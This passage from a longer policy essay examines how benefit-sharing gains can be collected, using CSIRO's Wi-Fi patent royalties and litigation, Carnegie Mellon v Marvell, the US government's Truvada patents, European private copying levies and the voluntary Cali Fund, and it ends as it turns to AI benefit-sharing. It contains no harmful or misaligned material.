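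The IEEE asked again before it adopted 802.11g in 2003 and 802.11n in 2009. CSIRO declined both times, but the IEEE built CSIRO's technology into both versions. CSIRO also confused matters when it wrote to companies in 2003, saying that its patents covered 802.11a and 802.11g and that it had agreed with the IEEE to license them on reasonable terms. It later told the recipients that it had no such obligation for 802.11g.

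Cisco argued that these letters bound CSIRO for every version. Judge Leonard Davis of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas disagreed in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014). He treated the letters as an offer that nobody had accepted, so CSIRO's promise covered only 802.11a. By then 802.11a was nearly obsolete. Of the 19.5 million Cisco products in dispute, fewer than 6,000 (under 0.03%) used that version alone. A promise that names one version of a standard can therefore lose nearly all its effect when the next version comes out, even if the patent is just as essential to it.

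### The rate card

In 2004 CSIRO sent companies a price list it called its rate card. A company that accepted within 90 days would pay $1.90 on each of its first million products, with the price falling in steps to $1.40 on sales beyond 20 million. After that the prices rose about every month, and a company that took more than 180 days would pay double, from $3.80 down to $2.80. A company selling five million products would owe $8.8 million if it accepted within 90 days and $17.6 million if it took more than 180.

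CSIRO approached 28 companies and none accepted, according to Technopolis Group's *Presenting the (economic) value of patents nominated for the European Inventor Award* (2012). Many of their reasons were commercial. Some companies feared that paying CSIRO would encourage other patent owners to ask for money too.

The rising price could only put pressure on a company that expected to pay it eventually, and the companies ended up paying far less. Patentology's *Five Reasons Why Ars Technica's Savaging of CSIRO is Appalling* (2012), by the Australian patent attorney Mark Summerfield, estimates that CSIRO earned about 18 cents in total for each licensed device, roughly an eighth of the lowest price on the rate card. On 100 million devices, the rate card would have cost a company at least $140 million, while a settlement at 18 cents would have cost $18 million plus legal fees. The estimate is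 rough, since it mixes Australian and American dollars and assumes that the licences covered 90% of all devices sold by 2012. But holding out seems to have been a good decision for most of these companies.

### From one small defendant to the phone networks

CSIRO began by suing one small Japanese company, Buffalo Technology, in Texas in 2005. A CSIRO official said Buffalo had "picked itself" by calling the agency swindlers. Judge Davis ruled that Buffalo had infringed the patent, and in 2007 he ordered it to stop selling the infringing products in the United States. American courts rarely grant such orders to patent owners that make no products, but Davis accepted that CSIRO was different because the loss of licence income was delaying its research, and a payment years later could not make up for the lost time. In 2008, before the case had settled anything for the rest of the industry, an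 appeals court reopened the question of whether the invention was obvious.

Six larger companies, Dell, Intel, Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard, Netgear and Apple, asked American courts to declare the patent invalid before CSIRO sued them. By 2009 CSIRO was fighting 14 companies in four cases. Hewlett-Packard settled first and the other 13 followed. iTnews' *CSIRO patent case closes with secret deals* reports that the terms were confidential. The settlements totalled about A$205 million.

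CSIRO next sued the American phone carriers AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, which sold smartphones containing Wi-Fi equipment but did not make the equipment. Their settlements brought in another A$220 million in 2012, iTnews' *CSIRO settles suits over wi-fi* reports. By then CSIRO had 23 licensees, which made up about 90% of the industry.

Suing the networks let CSIRO collect on phones sold in the United States but made in countries where it had no patents. It had none in China, Canada, Russia or Latin America, so a factory in China could make phones for those markets without owing CSIRO anything. But a network that sold the same phones in the United States infringed the American patent. CSIRO charged once for each finished product, and a licence at any point in the supply chain covered the other companies that handled the product.

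Some makers were too small to be worth suing. Nigel Poole, a CSIRO executive, expected CSIRO to license about three billion of the five billion Wi-Fi devices sold by the time the patent expired. He told Technopolis Group that CSIRO "did not achieve what we could have, but we have achieved something." The American patent expired on 22 November 2013, and anyone could then use the invention for free.

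### A tax on the companies that built Wi-Fi?

The technology blog Techdirt complained in *CSIRO Taxes Innovators To Fund Innovators?* that CSIRO had taken money from the companies that brought working products to market, and argued that a taxpayer-funded agency should leave its inventions in the public domain. In 2012 the journalist Joe Mullin wrote in Ars Technica that American consumers would make an involuntary donation to an Australian agency through the prices of their devices.

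CSIRO's charge was a royalty rather than a levy, because the agency could collect it only on products covered by a valid patent. The critics' comparison with a tax is fairer if they meant that buyers probably paid part of the charge without knowing it. But those buyers also got faster Wi-Fi, and would presumably have paid a few cents for it.

Techdirt's point about taxpayers works best within one country. If an American agency funds research and then charges American companies to use it, the same public may pay twice. But Australians had paid for CSIRO's research, and most of the users were elsewhere. According to a leaked cable that Patentology quotes, CSIRO official Jack Steele told American diplomats that most of the benefits of a CSIRO invention would go to Americans, because the United States had 300 million people and Australia had 20 million. Licensing let Australian taxpayers recover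 some of those benefits. This is an argument for benefit-sharing between countries, though here the recipient was a rich country.

A more difficult objection is that the industry may not have learned anything from CSIRO. The IEEE based 802.11a on a proposal from the telecommunications companies Lucent and NTT, and the NTT engineer who submitted it testified that he had never heard of CSIRO. About 20 research groups were working on wireless networking at the time. Patent infringement does not require copying, so Summerfield is right to call this legally irrelevant. It matters more to what CSIRO deserved. If another group would have published the same solution a year later, CSIRO gave the world one extra year of fast Wi-Fi, while its American patent lasted nearly 18 years.

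Mullin also doubted that the patent was valid. The US Patent Office re-examined it three times and upheld it. Summerfield adds that large companies would hardly have settled for tens of millions of dollars each if they thought they could win a case that cost $4 million or $5 million to defend. This is weaker evidence than it seems. A company with an 80% chance of winning, but $200 million to pay if it lost, would face an expected cost of

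$$0.2 \times \$200\text{m} + \$5\text{m} = \$45\text{m}$$

It might well settle for $30 million while believing that the patent was probably invalid.

### CSIRO v Cisco

Most of CSIRO's prices are confidential because they are in private settlements, but its case against Cisco, which began in July 2011, is the exception. Cisco agreed not to dispute that the patent was valid or that its products infringed it, so the trial in February 2014 was only about how much Cisco owed. The trial covered about 18.1 million products sold under Linksys, Cisco's consumer brand, and 1.5 million sold under Cisco's own name.

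CSIRO's expert started from the extra profit that Cisco made on products with the patented technology, compared with products using 802.11b, an older version of Wi-Fi that did not need the patent. For Linksys products, the difference ranged from $6.12 to $89.93. He then used his professional experience to reduce this to a royalty of between $1.35 and $2.25. Davis found this last step arbitrary. The Linksys comparison also relied on one product of each type, from one shop's website, in one month. The newer products had other improvements, such as better security, which the expert had not valued separately. His proposed royalties were also higher than the early-acceptance rates on CSIRO's own rate card.

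Cisco's expert used the Radiata licence, which set royalties as a percentage of chip prices. Davis rejected this too, because Radiata's founders had close ties to CSIRO and the company had taken on other obligations, such as giving CSIRO free use of any improvements. The licence also dated from 1998, when hardly anyone was selling wireless networks to consumers.

Davis calculated his own royalty from two offers. CSIRO had asked for up to $1.90 in its rate card, and a Cisco executive had informally suggested $0.90 in 2005. Davis considered the 15 factors that American courts commonly use to set a royalty and decided that they roughly cancelled out, which left a range of $0.90 to $1.90 depending on volume. He reduced the range by 27.4% for Linksys products because they had lower profit margins.

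| | Royalty | Total |
|---|---|---|
| CSIRO's proposal | $1.35 to $2.25 per product | $30.2 million |
| Cisco's proposal | $0.03 to $0.37 per chip | About $1.1 million |
| Trial court, Linksys products | $0.65 to $1.38 per product | $14.7 million |
| Trial court, Cisco products | $0.90 to $1.90 per product | $1.6 million |

The $16.2 million award came to about 83 cents per product. Patentology's *CSIRO Scores US$16m Wi-Fi Win Over Cisco* (2014) points out that an award midway between the two proposals would have been $15.6 million.

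Delay had also made the award smaller. At Davis's royalty rates, Cisco's sales from 2004 until the patent expired would have earned CSIRO $22 million. But American law bars damages for infringement more than six years before a lawsuit, so CSIRO lost the royalties on sales before July 2005, which came to $5.7 million, or about 26%. Those sales carried the highest rates, which applied to Cisco's first few million products.

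CSIRO's price was high compared with those of other Wi-Fi patents. In the *Innovatio* case, the court set a price of about 10 cents for a set of 19 patents, and Cisco then settled the dispute for about 3.2 cents per device, according to Essential Patent Blog.

### How cheap chips shrink a royalty

The Radiata licence charged 5% of the chip price on the first 100,000 chips and as little as 0.5% after three million. A 5% royalty on an $18 chip is 90 cents. Cisco's expert calculated a top royalty of 37 cents for Linksys, which implies an average cost of about $7.40 for the chip and its antenna:

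$$\frac{\$0.37}{0.05} = \$7.40 \qquad\qquad \$7.40 \times 0.005 = \$0.037$$

At the lowest rate, CSIRO would have received less than four cents per chip, although the invention did the same work as before. The fall in chip price from $18 to $7.40 cuts the royalty by 59%, and the volume discount cuts the remainder by 90%. Cheap chips were therefore only part of why Cisco's proposal was so low. Over the life of the licence, Cisco paid CSIRO a little more than $900,000.

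Davis thought chips were the wrong royalty base in any case. He compared using them to valuing a book by the cost of its paper, ink and binding. He also thought infringement had made chips cheap, because nearly every maker was avoiding a royalty it owed. But the effect was small. If every chip maker had paid 83 cents and added it to the price, a $7.40 chip would have cost $8.23, and a royalty of 0.5% would have risen from 3.7 cents to 4.1.

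A fixed sum per product avoids the shrinkage but takes a larger share of the price as the price falls. Ninety cents is 5% of an $18 chip, 12% of a $7.40 chip and 45% of a $2 chip. If the price keeps falling, the charge could eventually make the cheapest versions unprofitable. A contract can require the parties to review the sum every few years, though each review gives them something new to dispute.

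### Leaving out the value of the standard

Cisco appealed, arguing that every royalty calculation must begin with the chip. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected that argument in *Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2015). The two offers that Davis used were for this patent alone, so the negotiators had already separated the patent's value from that of the rest of the product.

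But the judges threw out the $16.2 million because Davis had not excluded the value the patent gained from being in the standard. A royalty may reflect how much better an invention is than the alternatives, but not the fact that everyone has to use it once the standard requires it. CSIRO argued that this rule applied only to owners that had promised to license on reasonable terms, which it had mostly refused to do. The judges applied it to all standard-essential patents.

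Suppose engineers can choose between a patented method and a free one. The patented method is faster, which is worth $2 to the buyer of each device. Either method would also give each buyer $20 of value once everyone used it, because any laptop would then connect to any router. If the standard requires the patented method, a maker that abandons it loses both benefits:

$$\$2 + \$20 = \$22$$

An owner free to hold up the industry might ask for nearly $22 per device. Under the court's rule, it can get at most $2. On 100 million devices, the owner receives up to $200 million, and $2 billion remains with the makers and buyers. Buyers get most of that if the makers compete hard on price. Otherwise the makers keep more of it, and patent law doesn't require them to pass it on.

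This limits what patent royalties can do for benefit-sharing. An American court setting a royalty has to leave out the value that comes from everyone using the same technology, even if the patent owner is a public agency that would spend the money on research. That value may be the largest part of what the technology is worth, and no single inventor created it, so it seems natural to share it with the public.

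The owner still benefits from a standard's popularity in one way, because it collects its $2 on every device. If the method had been left out of the standard and used in only a million devices, it would have earned $2 million. *Damages Issues in CSIRO v. Cisco* (Comparative Patent Remedies, 2015) argues from this that the court went too far. On this view, courts are right to exclude hold-up and to give each patent only its share of the standard's technical value, but an award can still grow with an invention's use, because an invention that more people use is worth more.

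An invention's quality is also hard to separate from the standard's success when that quality helped cause the success. CSIRO's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2016), which asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, pointed out that 802.11b was an IEEE standard too. Products using the patented technology replaced it within a few years. Since both versions were standards, that status cannot explain why one replaced the other. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because 802.11g products also worked with 802.11b equipment, which made switching easy for customers.

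The appeals court told the trial court to reconsider the starting prices as well. After the IEEE adopted its technology, CSIRO had refused to make further promises, so its rate card may have charged for the standard's value. The $0.90 suggestion might have the same problem, or might include an amount for avoiding a lawsuit. The judges also thought Davis had dismissed the Radiata licence too quickly. Cisco and CSIRO had amended it in 2001 and 2003, close to when they would have negotiated a new one, without changing the royalty rates.

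In *Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2016), the US Supreme Court declined to hear CSIRO's appeal, which left the rule in place. The case returned to Texas and ended on 17 May 2017, nearly six years after it began. RPX's summary of the court file gives that date but no final payment, so the $16.2 million is one judge's valuation of the patent, not a record of what Cisco paid.

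### Carnegie Mellon and the chips that stayed abroad

Carnegie Mellon University won far more from a single company, the American chipmaker Marvell. Two of the university's researchers had patented a way to read data accurately from hard disks despite magnetic noise, and the university sued Marvell in 2009. In December 2012 a jury awarded it 50 cents on each of 2.34 billion chips, or $1.17 billion, and the judge later increased the award to about $1.5 billion.

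The chips were made in Asia, and most never entered the United States. The university argued that Marvell owed royalties on them anyway, because it had designed and tested the chips in California using the patented method, and those tests had led to the orders. In August 2015 the Federal Circuit agreed that the testing infringed the patents, but not that it made Marvell liable for every chip sold as a result. The royalty could cover only chips that were made, used or sold in the United States, or imported into it.

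About 557 million chips had been imported:

$$557\text{m} \times \$0.50 \approx \$278\text{m}$$

The appeal judges upheld that part of the award and removed the trial judge's increase. They ordered a new trial on the other 1.8 billion chips to decide whether Marvell had sold them in California even though it delivered them abroad. A sale can involve negotiation, a contract, payment and delivery in different countries, and the law was unclear about which of these determined where the sale took place.

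Marvell settled for $750 million in February 2016, before the new trial. That was about 32 cents for each of the original 2.34 billion chips, and well over double the amount the appeals court had upheld. Marvell seems to have paid the university more partly because a second jury might have found that the foreign sales took place in California.

CSIRO had patents in 19 countries, though its trial against Cisco covered only American sales. The payment owed to an inventor with patents in only one country depends on how much of a company's business involves that country, and the company can often choose where to do that business.

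### The government's HIV-prevention patents

The US government had a strong public case against the drug company Gilead and still lost. In the mid-2000s, scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, found that a combination of two HIV drugs protected monkeys when given before exposure to a virus similar to HIV. Gilead had supplied the drugs for the research and already sold the combination as Truvada, a treatment for people with HIV. The government patented the drugs' use to prevent infection.

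In 2012, Truvada became the first drug approved in the United States for HIV prevention, and Gilead earned billions of dollars from that use. Gilead declined to take a licence, and the government sued in November 2019, seeking more than $1 billion.

Gilead argued that other people had already described using the drugs for prevention, so the government had not invented it. In May 2023 a jury in Delaware found that the patents were invalid and that Gilead had not infringed them. Gilead had also sued over the agreements under which it supplied the drugs, and in 2022 a judge decided that the government had broken some of them by failing to tell Gilead promptly about its inventions.

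The government and Gilead settled in January 2025. The government dropped its appeal, and Gilead received a licence to current and future government patents on HIV prevention. The announcement did not mention a royalty for the government.

The government needed a valid patent to collect royalties from Gilead, because paying for research does not create a right to them. Many people would consider taxpayers' support for research that Gilead profited from a good reason for the company to share the profits, but the size of that support no longer mattered once the jury rejected the government's patents. CSIRO would have been in the same position if it had lost one of the early cases.

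### Who received the money

CSIRO gave A$150 million of its income from the Wi-Fi patent to the Science and Industry Endowment Fund (SIEF), which pays for Australian research (SIEF, *Annual Report 2013–14*, 2014). The gift equalled nearly three quarters of the 2009 settlements and about a third of everything CSIRO had collected from the patent by 2015. Within five years, the fund had committed almost A$120 million to projects. In a report included in CSIRO (2024), the fund's trustee, who had earlier worked on a stem cell project the fund financed, credits the gift with reviving the fund.

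Macquarie University also received a share. At the Cisco trial, an expert testified that CSIRO had agreed to give the university 25% of the royalties from the Radiata licence, because only 75% of their value came from CSIRO's patent. Cisco paid about $900,000 in royalties, so the university's share would be about $225,000. The university later announced a final payment under a 2005 royalty-sharing agreement but did not give the amount. It said the money was for chip technology it had developed with CSIRO, so the 25% may not have applied to the large settlements.

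Neither arrangement paid the public directly. Australians benefited to the extent that the research was useful or saved their government money, and people elsewhere benefited from Wi-Fi itself. Carnegie Mellon, a private university, shared its settlement with its lawyers and the two inventors.

In September 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that taxpayers receive half of the benefit when government-funded university research leads to a patent. He made the proposal in an interview, without a bill or a draft regulation.

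The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities own inventions they make with federal money. They have to share the royalties with the inventors and spend the rest, after costs, on research or education. The government can use the inventions without paying but does not ordinarily get a share of the income. There is a small exception for organisations that run government-owned laboratories. If a laboratory's patent income, after costs and inventors' shares, is more than 5% of its annual budget, the organisation pays 15% of the excess to the Treasury. A laboratory with a budget of $1 billion would therefore owe nothing on the first $50 million of that income.

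Taking half from every university would probably require Congress to change the act. Lutnick also did not define the royalty base. If a university earns $10 million from patents and spends $3 million on patent fees and lawyers, half the gross income is $5 million and half the net is $3.5 million. If the inventors' share were also deducted first, half the net would be smaller still.

Even a generous definition would raise little money. The University of California, one of the largest American research institutions, spent nearly $5 billion on research in its 2011 financial year and received $202.4 million in licensing income, according to figures Summerfield cites. Half of that income would have been about $101 million, or two cents for every dollar it spent on research.

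## Levies and funds that charge without tracing each use

CSIRO could collect royalties on Wi-Fi because it had a valid patent and knew which companies sold products that used it. West German composers in the 1950s also had a legal right, but they could not find the people who used their music. The country's highest civil court held in 1955 that people needed permission to tape protected music at home. GEMA, a collecting society that licenses music for its members and passes on the fees, then wanted dealers to take the name of everyone who bought a tape recorder. In 1964 the court refused to require this, because GEMA could have used the names only by finding out what people did in their own homes.

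In 1965, the West German parliament allowed people to tape music at home without permission and required the companies that made or imported the recorders to pay for this copying through a levy. The companies owed the levy on every recorder, whatever its buyer did with it.

### How a private copying levy works

Many European countries now have a levy of this kind. The EU's 2001 copyright directive lets a country permit private copying if rightholders receive "fair compensation", and lets the country choose how to provide it. The permission covers copies that people make for themselves, such as songs copied from a CD to a phone. It does not cover piracy, and in 2014 the CJEU ruled that a levy may not compensate for copies from illegal sources.

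A levy needs a tariff for each kind of device. In France, a commission sets the tariffs. Rightholders hold half its seats, and manufacturers, importers and consumers hold most of the rest. The commission uses surveys of what people copy onto phones, tablets and memory cards, and charges more for devices with more storage. Its 2021 scale set €14 for a new phone with more than 64 gigabytes. In Germany, collecting societies negotiate tariffs with industry associations. An agreement from the mid-2010s set €6.25 for a consumer's phone and about half that for a business phone.

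The manufacturer or importer reports how many devices it has sold and pays a collecting society the tariff on each one. It can add the charge to its price, so the buyer bears the cost without dealing with the society. France collected roughly €250 million to €300 million a year this way in the early 2020s. In Germany, 20 million consumer phones at €6.25 each would bring in €125 million, before counting tablets and computers.

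Like CSIRO's fixed royalty, the charge takes up a larger share of the price of cheap products. In France it is 7% of the price of a €200 phone and 1.4% of the price of a €1,000 phone, even though their owners may copy the same songs.

### Dividing the money among authors

Surveys, rather than checks of individual phones, are used to estimate how much of the copying is music, film, text or pictures, and the rightsholders in each category get a matching share of the levy. French law gives half of the music share to authors, a quarter to performers and a quarter to record producers. Collecting societies then divide the money among individual works, mostly by using sales and broadcasts to estimate how much each work was copied.

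Suppose there is €10 million to divide and music accounts for 60% of copying. Authors receive €3 million of the €6 million for music. A song that makes up 0.01% of sales and airplay earns its authors €300, even if nobody has copied it. A song that people copy constantly but radio stations rarely play may earn almost nothing. The societies could track actual copying more closely only by inspecting people's phones, which the levy was supposed to avoid.

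Some of the money never reaches an author. A collecting society may not know who wrote an obscure song, or may have lost track of the writer's heirs. Under EU rules from 2014, a society that has tried to find the owner can treat the money as undistributable after three years, and the country can direct it to cultural or social uses. France sets aside a quarter of the levy for festivals, training and similar projects before distributing the rest, and Austria has set aside half for social and cultural purposes. The CJEU accepted the Austrian arrangement in principle in 2013, as long as the spending actually benefits rightholders and does not discriminate among them.

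### Buyers who never copy

Padawan, a Spanish company, sold blank discs and MP3 players. SGAE, a Spanish collecting society, demanded about €16,800 in levies on two years of Padawan's sales. Padawan refused to pay, objecting that the levy applied to every disc, including those that businesses used for their own records.

In *Padawan v SGAE* (2010), the CJEU ruled that a private copying levy must compensate authors for the harm such copying causes them. A country may charge the seller, because identifying every private user is impractical and the seller can pass on the cost. It may also assume that private buyers make full use of a device's copying function, without evidence that they have copied anything. But it may not apply the levy indiscriminately to equipment that is clearly for other uses, such as discs for a hospital's X-rays.

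The judgment left open how to spare professional buyers the levy. In 2013 the CJEU allowed countries to charge the levy on every device and refund professional buyers later, if practical difficulties justified this and the refund was not excessively difficult to claim. In 2016 it rejected an Italian scheme in which only the final buyer could claim a refund and exemptions for sellers depended on agreements with the collecting society.

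Refunds work better for large buyers. A hospital that buys 1,000 phones at the French tariff can recover €14,000, enough to justify the paperwork, while a dentist who buys one phone for the practice can recover only €14 and may not apply. Germany's lower tariff for business phones avoids some of this paperwork, but it also charges some businesses that copy nothing.

Private buyers who never copy get no refund. They have a reasonable complaint, but exempting them could cost more than it saved. Suppose half of 10 million phone buyers copy, and authors lose €70 million as a result. A levy of €7 per phone would cover that loss, but €35 million of it would come from buyers who do not copy. If finding out who copies cost €8 per buyer, the total would be €80 million, more than the authors had lost.

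Spain abolished its levy at the end of 2011 and paid authors from the state budget instead. In 2016 the CJEU ruled against this scheme because all taxpayers, including companies, contributed to the budget, so it did not ensure that private copiers bore the cost. Spain brought the levy back in 2017.

### The MP3 player outside the definition

The United States introduced a levy on digital recorders and blank digital media in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Manufacturers and importers owed 2% of a recorder's wholesale price, with a minimum of $1 and a usual maximum of $8, and 3% of the price of blank media. Two thirds of the money went to record companies and performers, and a third to songwriters and music publishers. Recorders also had to contain a system that prevented people from making copies of copies.

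In 1998 Diamond Multimedia launched the Rio, a portable MP3 player that held about an hour of music. Users copied songs from a CD to a computer and then to the Rio. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) sued to stop sales of the player because Diamond had not paid the levy and the player lacked the required copy controls.

The RIAA lost because of the Act's definitions. A device counted as a recorder only if it could copy a "digital musical recording", directly or from a transmission. The Act defined such a recording as an object containing only sounds and material incidental to them. A CD met that definition, but a computer's hard drive did not, because it also held programs and other files. A federal appeals court therefore decided in *RIAA v Diamond* (1999) that the Rio was not a recorder under the Act. The computer was not one either, because copying music was not its primary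 purpose.

A song could now be copied from a CD to a portable player without passing through any device subject to the levy. The trial judge had pointed out that other manufacturers could avoid the levy in the same way, by routing music through a computer. The appeals judges accepted that this might be true, but thought Congress had apparently written the loophole into the Act on purpose.

Portable players and computers soon replaced the digital tape recorders that Congress had in mind. Even at its peak, the levy raised only a few million dollars a year. Had the Act covered MP3 players, the $1 minimum per device would have raised at least $100 million for every 100 million sold in the United States.

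Germany avoided this problem in 2008 by extending its levy to any type of device that people use for private copying, whatever else the device does. The levy now covers phones and computers, so people who buy a computer for work or games also pay for music copying. This broader base strengthens the complaint that the levy charges people who don't copy.

Copies have since moved from devices to online storage. In 2022 the CJEU held that private copies on a cloud provider's servers also require compensation, but that a country need not charge the provider if levies on phones and computers already cover the harm. If people keep most of their files online and buy devices with little storage, a tariff based on device storage will bring in less.

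### A fund for genetic data

The Cali Fund has a much broader base than the American levy, but no company has to pay into it. Scientists publish the genetic sequences of plants, animals, fungi and microbes in databases that anyone can use for free. Companies use this digital sequence information to develop medicines, cosmetics and crops. In November 2024, the parties to the UN's biodiversity treaty, meeting in Cali, Colombia, agreed on a fund through which these companies should share the proceeds. It opened in February 2025.

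Tracing a product to a particular sequence is difficult because a company looking for a new enzyme may compare thousands of sequences from many countries and sell a product that contains none of them. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Executive summary of the studies commissioned pursuant to decision 15/9* (2024), which the treaty's secretariat prepared for the negotiators, assesses four points at which a company might owe money.

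Charging for downloads would be clear and predictable, but it would conflict with open access to the data and force the databases to take on new legal and financial tasks. Charging when a company uses a sequence in its research might require a system for tracking sequences and could discourage risky projects. Charging when a product goes on sale could raise more money, but someone would have to decide how much of the product's value came from the sequence. The last option, charging without any link to a specific sequence, is simpler but less precise about who benefits.

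The countries chose something close to the last option. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), which created the fund, gives an indicative rate of 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. The rate applies to companies that exceed at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Public databases, universities and public research institutes do not have to contribute money.

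The decision lists the sectors that may benefit from the data:

- pharmaceuticals
- food and health supplements
- cosmetics
- animal and plant breeding
- biotechnology
- laboratory equipment for sequencing and using genetic data
- related information, scientific and technical services, including artificial intelligence

The rule does not cover companies in these sectors that use no sequence data, directly or indirectly. The decision does not require them to prove this.

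A company with a 10% profit margin would owe the same amount under either rate. If companies may choose, those with higher margins will prefer the revenue rate and those with lower margins the profit rate. A drug maker with $10 billion in revenue and a 25% margin would owe $25 million on profit but only $10 million on revenue. A seed company with the same revenue and a 4% margin would owe $4 million on profit. A company that made a loss could owe nothing.

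### What companies have paid

The secretariat's study put the combined revenue of the main sectors at about $1.56 trillion in 2024. At 0.1%, they would pay

$$\$1{,}560\text{bn} \times 0.001 = \$1.56\text{bn per year}$$

At 1% of profit, with an assumed margin of 12.5%, the total would be $1.95 billion. Drug companies would supply about 38% of either amount. These figures are generous because they include companies below the size thresholds and revenue from products that may be unrelated to sequence data. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the UN had hoped for between $1 billion and $10 billion a year.

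By the end of 2025 the fund had received one contribution, $1,000 from TierraViva AI, a start-up that uses public sequence data. It had also earned $7 in interest and paid $10 in administrative fees, according to the accounts of the MPTF Office (2026), the UN office that administers the money. In its letter to the treaty's secretariat, TierraViva AI (2025) explained that it was too small to meet the threshold but wanted to support the fund's aims.

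By October 2026 the total had reached $7,085. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) lists the other contributors as the British company Prozomix, which gave $5,000, and the Belgian company E-BIOM, which gave $1,085. Two more companies had pledged a further $3,571. A company with $50 million in sales would owe $50,000 a year at the revenue rate, about seven times what the fund had received in 20 months.

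The fund cannot yet pay for its own operations, although the decision says that contributions should cover them. The Cali Fund Interim Secretariat's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026) explains that staff on partial loan from the treaty's secretariat did the work in 2025 because there were no resources for a permanent office. These staff chose a steering committee from 95 nominations and organised two meetings, one of which was held in person in Bonn and almost certainly cost more than the fund had collected.

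### Why a voluntary rate collects so little

Under the Cali Fund's founding decision, companies "should" contribute, and governments are "invited" to give them incentives to do so. Unlike a phone maker that refuses a patent licence, a drug company that ignores the fund does not risk a lawsuit, so it saves the whole $10 million. It may lose some goodwill, but customers are unlikely to know whether it has paid.

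Competition makes this worse. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the same problem discourages firms from sharing profits. A levy on phones avoids this problem because every importer owes the same tariff and can expect its rivals to raise their prices too.

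In return for contributing to the fund in line with its rules, a company receives a certificate that it has shared its benefits fairly for that year, and it is not expected to contribute more to the mechanism for the same data. But some countries have their own laws on access to genetic resources, and companies want to know that these countries will accept the certificate, because otherwise they could pay the fund and then face a second demand. Pakhi Das of the environmental group Plant-for-the-Planet told AFP that no country had, or was discussing, a law to encourage contributions.

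Drug companies also object to the rates. Sherrington and Healy found that IFPMA, the industry's international federation, had called them "premature" and "commercially unrealistic" in a submission to the treaty's secretariat. IFPMA wanted each company to choose its own contribution, and a guarantee that the fund would stay voluntary. The UK BioIndustry Association, which represents biotechnology companies, thought expectations for the fund were "unrealistically high" and asked for clear incentives to contribute.

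IFPMA is right that a drug's revenue also depends on clinical trials, manufacturing and other factors. The 0.1% rate partly allows for this, since it equals a 1% charge on a tenth of revenue. If the rate were the main obstacle, more companies would probably have paid a smaller sum. They were free to give a hundredth of the suggested amount, which would have been $100,000 for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

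### All revenue or some of it

At the next conference, in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, countries were still debating which revenue the payments should be based on. In a letter to ministers, *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the COP17 President asked whether companies should pay on their total revenue or be allowed to count only revenue from products that use sequence data.

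If a fifth of a company's $10 billion in revenue comes from such products, it owes $10 million if the charge applies to all its revenue and $2 million if it applies only to revenue from those products. Counting only those products ties the payment more closely to use, but somebody has to decide which products count. The company has the best information and a reason to keep the list short. As with the MP3 player, a narrow definition would also encourage companies to argue that their products fall outside it.

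*Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision by the president of the Convention on Biological Diversity's conference, would keep the existing rates while a working group studies charges on particular products and services. Two years after agreeing to the fund, countries had still not defined which activity makes a company a contributor, and the draft includes a request for views on what "direct and indirect use" means.

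The draft would let the steering committee issue certificates temporarily, which might persuade a few companies to pay, but it does not require contributions. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts in Yerevan and that the next conference will be in Quito in 2028. At that meeting, countries are due to review whether the fund works.

### Dividing money that has not arrived

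At least half of the Cali Fund should support Indigenous peoples and local communities, subject to national law and circumstances. They can receive the money through their governments or through institutions they choose. The rest is mainly for conservation, research and technical training in developing countries.

The draft from Yerevan includes a temporary formula, which the committee could use only once the fund reaches $150 million. With exactly that amount, the division would be:

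| Recipients | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries and economies in transition | Equal shares | $15 million |
| The same countries | National income per person, with more for poorer countries | $7.5 million |
| The same countries | An index of biodiversity | $52.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in those countries | The same three measures | $67.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developed countries | Reserved share | $7.5 million |

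None of these measures depends on which country's sequences companies used. A country with many species could receive a large share even if no company had ever used those species' sequences, much as a popular song can earn levy money without anyone copying it. The founding decision suggested considering where the genetic material came from, but acknowledged that this information is often incomplete.

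If companies with a tenth of the sectors' revenue paid the full 0.1%, the Cali Fund would pass $150 million in a year. Under the draft, the money already collected would stay in the fund until it passes that amount. Collecting societies hold undistributed money because they cannot find some of the people they owe, but the Cali Fund would hold it because it has too little to share among millions of intended recipients.

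### What compulsion changes

Private copying levies and the Cali Fund both give up on tracing individual uses, but they differ in nearly everything else.

| | Private copying levy | Cali Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Statute requires makers and importers to pay | Companies "should" contribute |
| Base | Each device or blank disc | A company's profit or revenue |
| Division | Surveys, sales data and shares set by law | Half for Indigenous peoples and local communities, the rest mainly for developing countries |
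| Sanction | Collecting society can sue for unpaid levies | None |

Levies and funds that charge without monitoring each use match payments only loosely to actual use, whether the money is for songwriters, forest communities or writers whose work trained an AI model. A legislature can decide to accept this drawback. Buyers who never copy music may resent the levy, and phone importers may object to funding French festivals, but the importers still have to pay.

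A voluntary fund has to persuade each contributor separately, so every rough estimate in its design gives a company another reason to wait. Vishaish Uppal, a director at the conservation group WWF-India, told AFP that the main obstacle companies cite is the lack of safeguards on how the fund will use their money. Better safeguards might persuade some of them to contribute, but would not persuade a company that is satisfied with the fund's spending and would still rather keep its $10 million.

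## What legal claim a benefit-sharing scheme could have on AI

The Cali Fund has published rates and a list of recipients, but no company is legally required to pay into it. A fund for sharing the gains from AI would be in the same position unless the law gave someone a claim on the companies that earn those gains. That claim could rest on patents, on copyright in the material used to train AI models, or on the public research and common knowledge behind the technology.

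### A patent pool without royalties

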